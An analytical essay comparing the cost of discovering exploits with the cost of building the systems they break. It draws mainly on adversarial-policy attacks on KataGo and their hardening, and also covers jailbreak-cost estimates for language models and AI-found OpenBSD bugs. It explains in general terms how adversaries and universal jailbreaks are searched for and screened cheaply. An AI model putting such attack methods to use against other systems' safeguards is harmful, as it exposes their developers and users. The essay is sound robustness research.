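# The cost of finding an exploit compared with the cost of building the system it breaks

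## What is being compared when an exploit is priced against the system it breaks?

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program for the board game Go that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, an engine stronger than any human player. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program wins by using an exploit, which is a way to make a system fail through a specific flaw without matching its general ability. Attackers do something similar when they break into software that took a large company years to write, or write prompts that get past a language model's safeguards.

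The cost of finding such a flaw, relative to the cost of building the system, affects whether a weaker party can defeat a stronger one. If finding a flaw costs a hundredth of what the system cost, a criminal with little money can get past a rich company's safeguards. Likewise, people with only a weaker AI system might be able to stop a stronger one. If finding a flaw costs about as much as building the system, the weaker party is unlikely to succeed in either case.

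Discovery cost is everything spent on finding a working exploit, including failed attempts. Build cost is what the builders spent to create the target system, in the same unit where possible. The cost ratio is discovery cost divided by build cost, so a ratio of 0.1 means the searchers spent a tenth of what the builders did. In the Go studies, the victim is the system under attack, and the adversary is the agent trained or searched for to beat it. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one victim, and it may be weak against other opponents.

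An adversary that took little time to train can beat a system without exploiting it. Somebody might invent a better training method and produce an engine stronger than KataGo in a fraction of the time, and Wang and colleagues write that they would hesitate to call this an attack. They look for a circle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary, because an agent in such a circle cannot be winning through general strength. They also track the adversary's training and playing time, since anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search deeper.

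### Four amounts that people call the cost

The cost of finding a bug can differ widely depending on whether it covers only the successful run or the whole search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports a search by the AI company Anthropic, which ran its model about a thousand times over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the network. All the runs together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". The larger amount is the discovery cost, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

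The thousand runs that cost $20,000 also produced several dozen other findings, so one could argue for charging the OpenBSD bug only a share of the total. An equal split would come to a few hundred dollars per finding, which is surely too low for the most serious ones. But the $20,000 is for the runs, and presumably excludes the wages of the people who set them up.

Reusing an exploit is a separate cost from finding it, and often a tiny one. In a textbook chapter, *Schneider on Security* (2007), the computer scientist Fred Schneider notes that designing an attack and launching it can cost very different amounts. Human experts learned the Go adversary's strategy and can now beat KataGo with it unaided in an evening's play. For language models, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures the computing that goes into a jailbreak, a prompt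 that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. By that measure, copying a list of ready-made jailbreaks from the internet takes no computing. The paper defends the measure by arguing that developers will probably patch the prompts on such a list, so they won't keep working.

Whether an attack is profitable depends heavily on how cheaply the exploit can be reused. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined a system's "Cost To Break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He wrote that one might think a system that costs $1,000 to break is safe enough to protect $100 from a thief, and added in a footnote that the thief must be unable to spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

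The price someone pays for a flaw depends on what the buyer can do with it and how many sellers there are, as well as on the work of finding it. Prices give some indication of cost, since few people will keep selling flaws for less than they spend finding them, but the two can differ widely.

### What a search costs on average

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p. The searcher then needs 1/p attempts on average to get one that works, so the expected cost is c/p. The OpenBSD figures roughly fit this formula. A run cost at most $20 on average and one run in a thousand found the bug, which gives an expected cost of at most $20,000.

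A search that finds nothing also puts an upper limit on p. The chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. So after n failures we can say with 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, gives a warning that also applies to flaws: seeing no events does not show that none can occur, so reviewers should ask how thorough the detection methods were.

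If each attempt costs c and has probability p of finding an exploit, the expected cost of finding one is c/p. If p is below 3/n after n failed attempts, that expected cost is above cn/3, or a third of the money spent on the failed search. This lower bound is less than people tend to assume when they read that experts looked hard and found nothing.

Suppose a company spends $10 million building a system. A tester pays $50 per attempt to break it and first succeeds on the 400th. Repeating the exploit then costs $1 in computing, and a broker offers $100,000 for it.

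| Amount | Invented figure | Share of the build cost |
|---|---|---|
| The search, all 400 attempts | $20,000 | 0.2% |
| The successful attempt alone | $50 | 0.0005% |
| One reuse of the exploit | $1 | 0.00001% |
| The price a buyer pays | $100,000 | 1% |

The cost ratio is 0.2%. Using one of the other amounts instead could produce an error of a factor of five in one direction or twenty thousand in the other.

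The 0.2% also depends heavily on luck. If the true chance of success is 1 in 400, about one tester in twenty will succeed within 20 attempts, having spent $1,000 or less. Another one in twenty will still be searching after 1,200 attempts and $60,000. A single reported discovery cost is therefore a rough guide to the average. Teams are also more likely to write up a search that worked, so I expect published figures to tend to be too low.

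The company then fixes the flaw, and the tester makes 400 fresh attempts, all of which fail. With 95% confidence, p is below 3/400, so the expected cost of the next exploit is above $6,667. Because the first exploit cost $20,000, the tester has spent another $20,000 and still cannot say that the fix made the system any harder to break. Raising the lower bound to $20,000 would take 1,200 failures in a row, at a cost of $60,000.

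*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, applies this arithmetic to real language models. The researchers look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most of a class of requests it should refuse. They estimate the cost of finding one by multiplying the price of a query by the number of candidate methods an attacker tries before one works and the number of queries each candidate takes. An attacker can reduce the last number by testing every candidate on 8 requests and running the full test of 103 only on those that pass. In one of the paper's cases, this costs about a seventh as much as running the full test every time.

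They also raise the estimate when the successful methods are near-copies of one another. This correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from the same pool will find a success just as soon whether or not the successes are alike. It makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool.

Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they use the rule of three to report a cost of more than $14,200. This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less, although they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. The bound applies only to the kinds of method in their pool, and it excludes the cost of developing FAR.AI's tools, which it assumes the attacker already has.

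### A formal definition from Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give the cost ratio an exact form. Take a victim that uses a fixed amount of computing per move. Its p-level training-compute-robustness is the smallest amount of computing with which anyone could train an adversary that beats it in at least a share 1 − p of games, while using no more computing per move than the victim does. Here p is the share of games that the victim may still win, and has nothing to do with the p of the search arithmetic. At the 50% level the adversary must win half its games, and at the 3% level 97% of them. Dividing by the computing that went into the victim gives the relative version:

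relative robustness at level p = (least training compute of any adversary that wins at least 1 − p of its games) ÷ (training compute of the victim)

Experiments can only give upper bounds on this quantity, because the minimum is over all possible ways of training an adversary and nobody can try them all. If a team trains a successful adversary in 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), the minimum is at most 2,000, but a failure shows only that the team's own method did not work with that much compute. The rule of three does give a lower bound, but only for someone who keeps making the same kind of attempt, and a better method may need less compute than that bound.

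At the 50% level, the relative figure cannot exceed 1, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against the original and costs the same to train. This limit does not apply at stricter levels, because a copy will not win 97% of the time. An attacker who can read the victim's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network, can copy them without any training, which reduces the cost at the 50% level to zero. Tseng and colleagues therefore work with "gray-box" access, in which the attacker can feed any position to the victim's network and see the output, but cannot see the weights.

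### Cost as a share of what?

The target's total cost is the obvious denominator for asking whether a weak party can beat a strong one, but outsiders often have to estimate it. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's training at more than 15,000 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues later put the same network at 21,681, which made the ratio for the original attack 10%. The total cost can also change for reasons unrelated to security. If a developer spends ten times as much on its next language model, all of it on general ability, and a jailbreak still costs $1,000, the ratio falls tenfold even though the attacker's task is just as hard.

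A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards would do better to compare the cost of finding an exploit with the cost of the defences alone, because a jailbreak gets past the defences and leaves the rest of the system intact. This ratio can't be calculated if nothing was spent on defences. KataGo's developers, for example, had not designed the version first attacked to resist this kind of attack, so there was no defence budget to divide by.

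The third candidate is the system of equal strength that takes the least compute to build, since makers may use more than they need. KataGo overtook two rival engines after 513 GPU-days, and one of those rivals had already won all 20 of its games against top professionals. The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, over four times as much, so finding the exploit took more compute than building a program that merely beats professionals. But the later KataGo is much stronger than the 513-day version, and the least compute needed to match it is presumably somewhere between 513 GPU-days and the full total used to train it.

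Using this denominator also helps avoid mistaking ordinary strong play for an exploit. Tseng and colleagues took the ordinary KataGo, trained for 21,681 GPU-days, and spent about 6,600 more hardening it against attack, for a total of 28,296. The ordinary KataGo used only 77% as much compute, yet it beats the hardened version in 66% of games. Since a normal engine can beat this victim at a ratio of 0.77, only a much lower ratio points to a flaw.

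Inherited work similarly complicates the exploit's side of the ratio. One victim, built on a different kind of network, took 563 GPU-days to train, and the adversary that beat it took 2,632, or 467% as much. But 2,223 of those GPU-days went into an earlier adversary that served as the starting point. The new training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's total. This lower figure applies only to an attacker who already has the earlier adversary.

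### Units, and what gets lost between them

The Go studies measure computing in days on one chip, Nvidia's V100, but a newer chip does more computing in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, prefer to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. They argue that the time an attack takes can vary enormously with the chip and the software, while the number of operations stays the same. They estimate a language model's FLOPs as twice its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 300 tokens performs about 4.8 trillion operations. Multiplying by a factor for the hardware or the rental contract converts FLOPs into GPU-hours or dollars.

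The reason for counting effort comes from older work in computer security, which rates a system by its "work factor", the amount of computing an attacker needs to break it. Studies of language models more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that work. If attacks succeed on the first attempt against one model and only on the tenth against another, both models score 100% in a test that allows ten attempts, although breaking the second took ten times the effort.

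A comparison in FLOPs leaves out human work, so it would count almost nothing for an expert who found a flaw by reading code for a month. Expert hours measure that work, but an hour from one of the best researchers is worth many from a beginner. Dollars can cover both wages and machines, which makes them the most useful unit for comparing different kinds of searches. But dollar figures go out of date as computing gets cheaper, and the price a customer pays to use a model may differ from what it costs the provider to run.

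Converting between expert time and machine time is the weakest step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays a statement by the security company Palo Alto Networks that leading AI models took under three weeks to do the equivalent of a full year of penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission. Turning this into a cost requires knowing how many testers that year represents, what the models' computing cost, and whether the testers would have found the same flaws.

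## How much compute did it take to beat the strongest Go engines?

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the engine uses these outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search through possible continuations. The positions it examines are counted as visits, and more visits mean stronger play. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network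 then plays the next games.

The first strong version of KataGo took little compute to train. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on about 27 V100 chips, using 513 GPU-days and generating 4.2 million games. ELF OpenGo, a superhuman engine from Facebook, had taken about 74 GPU-years, and KataGo beat it in 239 of 400 games when both engines did the same amount of search. KataGo's training continued on private hardware and later on volunteers' computers. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked dates from June 2022.

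Self-play teaches an engine to avoid simple tricks that beat it in training, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real engine trains only against opponents that play much as it does, so it may never see the positions in which it is weak.

### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps (small steps of simulated time). Each adversary trained for 20 million, or 1.5% to 2.9% as many. One training run took about 8 hours on 4 processor cores, which would cost $1.60 at an assumed five cents per core-hour.

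In one of the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. To test whether seeing the adversary caused the falls, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, typical reading in place of the adversary's real position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker.

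The attack worked better against some victims than others. In sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim in 88% of games but two others in only 62% and 45%, which was worse than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect that these were harder to confuse because fewer of the numbers they observe describe the adversary's body.

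They also retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then ran the attack again and got a new adversary that won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner.

The figure of under 3% covers only one training run. For each victim, the researchers trained five adversaries and kept the best, for a total of 100 million timesteps, or 7% to 15% of the victim's training. They had also tried 100 random combinations of training settings. If all of those ran to full length, they used at least 2 billion timesteps, more than any one victim's training, though that compute could be divided among 11 victims. The attack still cost very little money, but the ratio of its compute to the victim's was several times higher than the headline figure.

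These robots were also not very good at their games, so poor training could explain their vulnerability. It can't explain KataGo's, because KataGo is one of the strongest Go engines.

### How to train an opponent for one engine

Wang and colleagues combined the robot attack with KataGo's own training method. The adversary plays every game against a frozen copy of the victim, whereas in ordinary self-play both sides learn. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because its aim is to beat the victim, not imitate it.

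The tree search also had to change. KataGo's normal search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did this would predict beginner's moves for KataGo. So when it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search, the search runs KataGo's network and draws a move from the resulting probabilities. This requires access to the network's outputs but not to its weights.

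The adversary's prediction of the victim's moves is still imperfect, because it treats the victim as playing without search. Perfect prediction would require running the victim's whole search each time the adversary predicts a move, which would multiply the adversary's compute by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version that leaves out the victim's search.

The adversary's network starts with random weights, so at first it would lose every game against a strong engine and have no wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helps a little, because the network also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board, and it can learn this from lost games. A curriculum of progressively stronger victims helped more. KataGo's developer publishes networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against a weak early one and move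 to the next once it was winning more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, the researchers gradually increased that network's search, up to 131,072 visits per move, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the newest victim's, and needs about a forty-eighth as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

### Winning by getting the engine to pass

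The first successful adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train. In practice, training took 12 days on a single A6000, a newer graphics card than the GPU-day figure assumes. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the ​engine it was trained to beat. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, a setting where KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional.

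The adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo could capture those stones but passes instead, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, under which a player generally earns no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary therefore scores its corner, and KataGo gets nothing for most of its territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, its network predicted a win by 134 points on average, one move before it lost by 86.

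This attack becomes much less effective when the victim searches even a little. When the victim used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 visits the adversary could not win. A version of the adversary that simulated the victim's search used more compute and won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16.

Many Go players would say that KataGo won these games. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and the adversary would lose badly under that method. On this view, the attack exploits a scoring rule and is little evidence of how well KataGo plays Go.

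The same complaint applies to an attack on a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which KataGo's method is based. In *Approximate exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent in much the same way, using the victim's network during search. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The exploit again depended on how the network handled scoring at the end of the game. Nobody has measured the replica against human players, and estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman.

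The compute used for that attack is hard to compare with the compute used for the others. Timbers and colleagues trained their chess attacker for 400,000 minibatches (small sets of training examples). But most of the compute in this kind of training goes into playing the games that supply the examples, and the number of minibatches doesn't measure that.

Wang and colleagues answer the scoring objection partly by pointing out that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. The engine trained under many rule sets, with the current rules given to the network as an input, and the match used the most common rule set. The researchers also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. This is a fair reply, but someone who only wants a strong Go player could still dismiss the flaw.

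Their better reply was to block the exploit and attack again. They added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The patched engine was about as strong as the original and won all 1,600 games against the passing adversary. They then used the same attack method on the patched engine and found a different exploit that does not depend on scoring.

The patch also created a new flaw. In some positions, neither side can play in a shared area without losing stones there, so the right move is to pass. The patched engine has to play anyway. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, though it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

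### Capturing a ring of stones

The adversary trained against the patched engine wins by capturing one very large group. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the stones around it, but does not take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

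Wang and colleagues think a person who had played for a few months might find the moves that save the ring. KataGo's developer suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information would keep circling, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as safe. Rings are rare in normal games, which would explain why self-play did not correct the mistake.

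This "cyclic" attack still works when KataGo does a great deal of search. With 600 visits per move, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo had a million visits and 72% when it had 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The 82% and 72% figures come from only 50 games each, so the 72% could be off by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake and gave it a billion visits to find a better move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

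Both adversaries play Go badly. A novice on the research team beat both, winning two games against the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### The attack's cost as a share of KataGo's

The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much compute as the passing one. It was already winning well before the end of that run, so a weaker exploit would have taken less. The table compares the compute used at several stages with three estimates of the compute used to build the engines: 513 GPU-days for the 2019 KataGo, and either 15,881 or 21,681 for the network that the adversaries beat.

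| What the attack achieved | GPU-days | Share of 513 | Share of 15,881 | Share of 21,681 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick: 99.9% of games, no search | 20.4 | 4% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| Cyclic run: first network to beat the engine without search | 164 | 32% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cyclic run: 65% at 4,096 visits | 750 | 146% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Cyclic run: 94% at 4,096 visits | 1,206 | 235% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
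| Cyclic run: 96% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 433% | 14% | 10% |

The cyclic rows at 4,096 visits show win rates against the patched engine. The 164 GPU-days figure comes from Tseng and colleagues. At that stage, the network captured large non-ring groups that were short of liberties, as it had not yet converged on capturing rings.

The two larger estimates of the compute used to build the engine differ because nobody recorded how much the volunteers contributed. Wang and colleagues knew that an earlier phase of training had taken 6,730 GPU-days and how many training examples it had produced. They assumed that each later example took at least as much compute as the earlier average, and called the result a lower bound. Tseng and colleagues accounted for the larger networks and additional search per move in the later phase. Their method is more careful, so 10% is probably a better figure for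 the full cyclic attack than 14%. By either estimate, the attack took much less compute than the engine, but the ratio would be too uncertain to rank two victims of similar robustness.

Dividing by 513 gives a very different result. The compute needed to build a superhuman engine in 2019 would have been enough to find the passing trick, but not an attack that works against a searching KataGo. The cyclic attack took substantial compute in absolute terms.

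But the 2019 engine would almost never beat the 2022 one. Ratings estimated by Wang and colleagues imply that the 2019 network at 1,600 visits would win about one game in 220 against the newer network at only 512. An adversary trained for 750 GPU-days, about one and a half times the 2019 network's 513, won 65% of its games against the newer network at 4,096 visits. A normal engine trained for 2,223 GPU-days would do better than the 2019 one, but winning 97% of games through ordinary strength would presumably take more training than the victim had. The comparison with 513 GPU-days therefore shows that the attacker needed substantial compute, but not that winning by building a strong engine would have taken less.

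Most of the attack's compute went to running the victim. The cyclic adversary played about 1 million training games and KataGo about 57 million, so the attack used 14% of the compute but less than 2% of the games. Late in the curriculum, the victim examined up to 131,072 positions per move, all using the attacker's compute. An engine that takes a lot of compute to run therefore takes a lot to attack by this method, even if it took little to train. The attacker's compute still rose far more slowly than the victim's search. Reaching a 65% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits took between four and five times as much compute as the first wins against it without search.

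The last thousand GPU-days raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points. They presumably mattered more for the games at a million visits and above, a level the curriculum never reached.

All these figures cover only the final training runs. They leave out labor and other experiments, including earlier ones that Wang and colleagues mention against a slightly older network. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, computing cost about $490 for the passing attack, $53,000 for the cyclic attack and $520,000 for the victim. The attack paper lists eleven authors, whose time may well have cost more than the computing. KataGo also took years of its developer's work. With wages included, the ratio of the attack's cost to KataGo's could be well above or below 10%, and neither side has published enough to estimate it well.

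### Using the attack again

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practiced against it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw in that time. Yet once a computer had found the cyclic attack, a person could carry it out without computer assistance.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. A human attacker first sets up the inside group and gets the engine to surround it, then encircles that ring of stones. The attacker has to make the capture certain before the engine starts to defend, and needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest KataGo bot then available there, which had no connection to the researchers. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional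 to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another open-source engine, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

Pelrine did this without access to the engines' networks. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. According to the website, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

The adversary itself did much worse against engines it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, and the other engines often replied differently. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adjust when an opponent played unexpectedly.

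A 3.5% win rate is remarkable for a program that plays like a beginner, because the best human players almost never beat these engines. It may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At these rates, a win takes an average of about 16 games against Leela Zero and 28 against ELF OpenGo.

The cyclic attack also works against other Go engines, so comparing its compute with KataGo's training alone overstates its relative size. The attack took 2,223 GPU-days, less than 5% of the nearly 49,000 it took to train KataGo and ELF OpenGo together. ELF OpenGo accounts for about 27,000 of those, and adding the other engines would lower the attack's share further. This calculation includes wins that needed a skilled human player but leaves out that player's time. It also holds only while the engines remain unpatched, and KataGo's developer began training newer versions on ring positions in December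 2022.

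## Does hardening a Go engine make the next exploit expensive?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the ring-capturing attack with adversarial training, which exposes a system to attacks so that it learns to resist them. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions he had written by hand, modelled on the adversary's rings. After online Go players found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, and the rest of the training was ordinary self-play.

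The new engines learned to beat the old attack. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the May 2023 engine, playing without search, won 94% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary, this time against the May 2023 engine. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when the engine used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000.

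Tseng and colleagues asked whether more of this training, or a different defence, would work better. They tried three defences and attacked each with the method that had produced the original adversary.

### More ring positions

By December 2023, KataGo had been learning from ring positions for a year, and two new attacks beat it.

One of them, the "gift" attack, exploits the superko rule rather than rings. The rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back, which superko forbids. The adversary arranges the position so that the gift revives one of its own dead groups. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift adversary still won 91% of games at 512 visits, after 1,865 GPU-days of training.

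The other attack also captures a ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues call it "continuous" because they kept switching to the latest KataGo network while training the attack. The attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all of its roughly 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 engine at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

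Wu used very little compute on this defence. KataGo's training took about 10,400 GPU-days between the first ring positions and the December 2023 engine. If a game that starts from a ring takes as much compute as any other, the ring games used perhaps 10 to 30 GPU-days. The continuous attack took 1,098 GPU-days, not counting the training of the adversary it started from, so the attackers used at least 30 times as much compute as the defender in that exchange.

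Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack, also tried to copy the new ones by hand. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, he managed the gift attack only at a single visit. He failed more than 20 times with the continuous attack before winning a game at 512 visits. The later big-ring attack was much easier for him to reuse, working on his third attempt against the December 2023 engine at 4,096 visits.

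### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence depended on people noticing new kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues automated this step. They started with the undefended June 2022 engine and its original adversary, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the engine trained first, playing a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and itself in the rest to preserve its general strength. The adversary then trained against the hardened engine.

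With at least 16 visits, the engine usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. It rarely won every game, even though those adversaries play weak and repetitive Go. The ninth adversary, which no engine had trained against, won 59% of games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The compute needed for an attack did rise over the nine rounds. In the first round, the adversary needed 238 GPU-days to work up to an engine using 1,024 visits. In the ninth, it needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits, which is about four times the compute for half the search. The trend in between is hard to interpret because the adversaries in rounds five to eight never got past 64 visits. The ninth adversary beat all of the engines from those rounds too, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining a poor attack, rather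 than that the engines had become robust.

A real attacker would not have taken part in the nine rounds. To imitate one, the researchers took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it directly against the final engine. This produced the "atari" attack, which leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for being open to capture on the next move. The attack took 1,401 GPU-days in total and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

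Another outside attack started from the finished original adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. This adversary passes for its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training* explains that the engine could sometimes win at once by passing too, because White gets points for moving second, but a default setting in KataGo prevents this. Changing the setting stops the attack when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting changed would have produced a different ring attack.

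A person who knows how to stop one of these ring attacks can almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. The attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. The engine seems to have learned to handle each variation more or less separately, so fixing one did little to protect it against the next.

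### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it across the board layer by layer. Wu suspected that this was why KataGo misjudged rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might process a ring as a whole.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine built on a vision transformer, which divides the board into small square patches. The engine learned only from games against itself, and training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the top professionals with 32,768 visits and somewhat above them with 65,536. They commissioned three games against professionals, and the engine won two. It lost the third after misplaying a complicated corner opening. KataGo once had the same weakness, which Wu fixed by adding positions to its training.

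The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, and found it the easiest of the hardened engines to exploit.

This makes it unlikely that convolution causes the flaw. Self-play is a more plausible cause, since all the engines that lost to ring attacks probably learned that way. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it trained and its play improved. So did a small convolutional engine that the researchers trained for comparison.

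The attack also worked on 13-by-13 boards, and at 512 visits the engine misjudged a ring that the researchers had constructed on an 11-by-11 board. This suggests that the problem isn't just a 16-layer network being too shallow to follow a large ring, because such a network should do better on small boards. A much deeper transformer might still behave differently.

### The costs side by side

The table gives each attack's total compute, including the compute used for any earlier adversary it started from, and how much of that total was new. The ratio is the attack's total compute divided by the engine's.

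| Engine | Engine's GPU-days | Attack | Attack's GPU-days | New GPU-days | Ratio | Win rate (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 21,681 | Original ring | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | Retrained ring | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 1,701 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Continuous ring | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
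| May 2024 | 41,511 | Big ring | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Atari ring | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Stalling ring | 2,434 | 211 | 9% | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer | 563 | Retrained ring | 2,632 | 409 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

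Against the hardened KataGo engines, the attacks that still worked at 4,096 visits or more each took about 3,400 to 7,300 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. They also won less often. Attack compute mostly stayed near a tenth of KataGo's training compute, because the latter was growing too. Nearly all of KataGo's added compute went into training for ordinary play. The big-ring attack's 3,671 GPU-days equal 17% of the compute used to train the 2022 engine, compared with 10% for the original attack.

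*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), FAR.AI's summary of the work, concludes that the new attacks were harder to find and took more compute than the attack on undefended KataGo. I am less sure. Each attack that held up at high search started from an earlier adversary, so its total compute could not have been below 2,223 GPU-days and would have risen even if hardening had achieved nothing.

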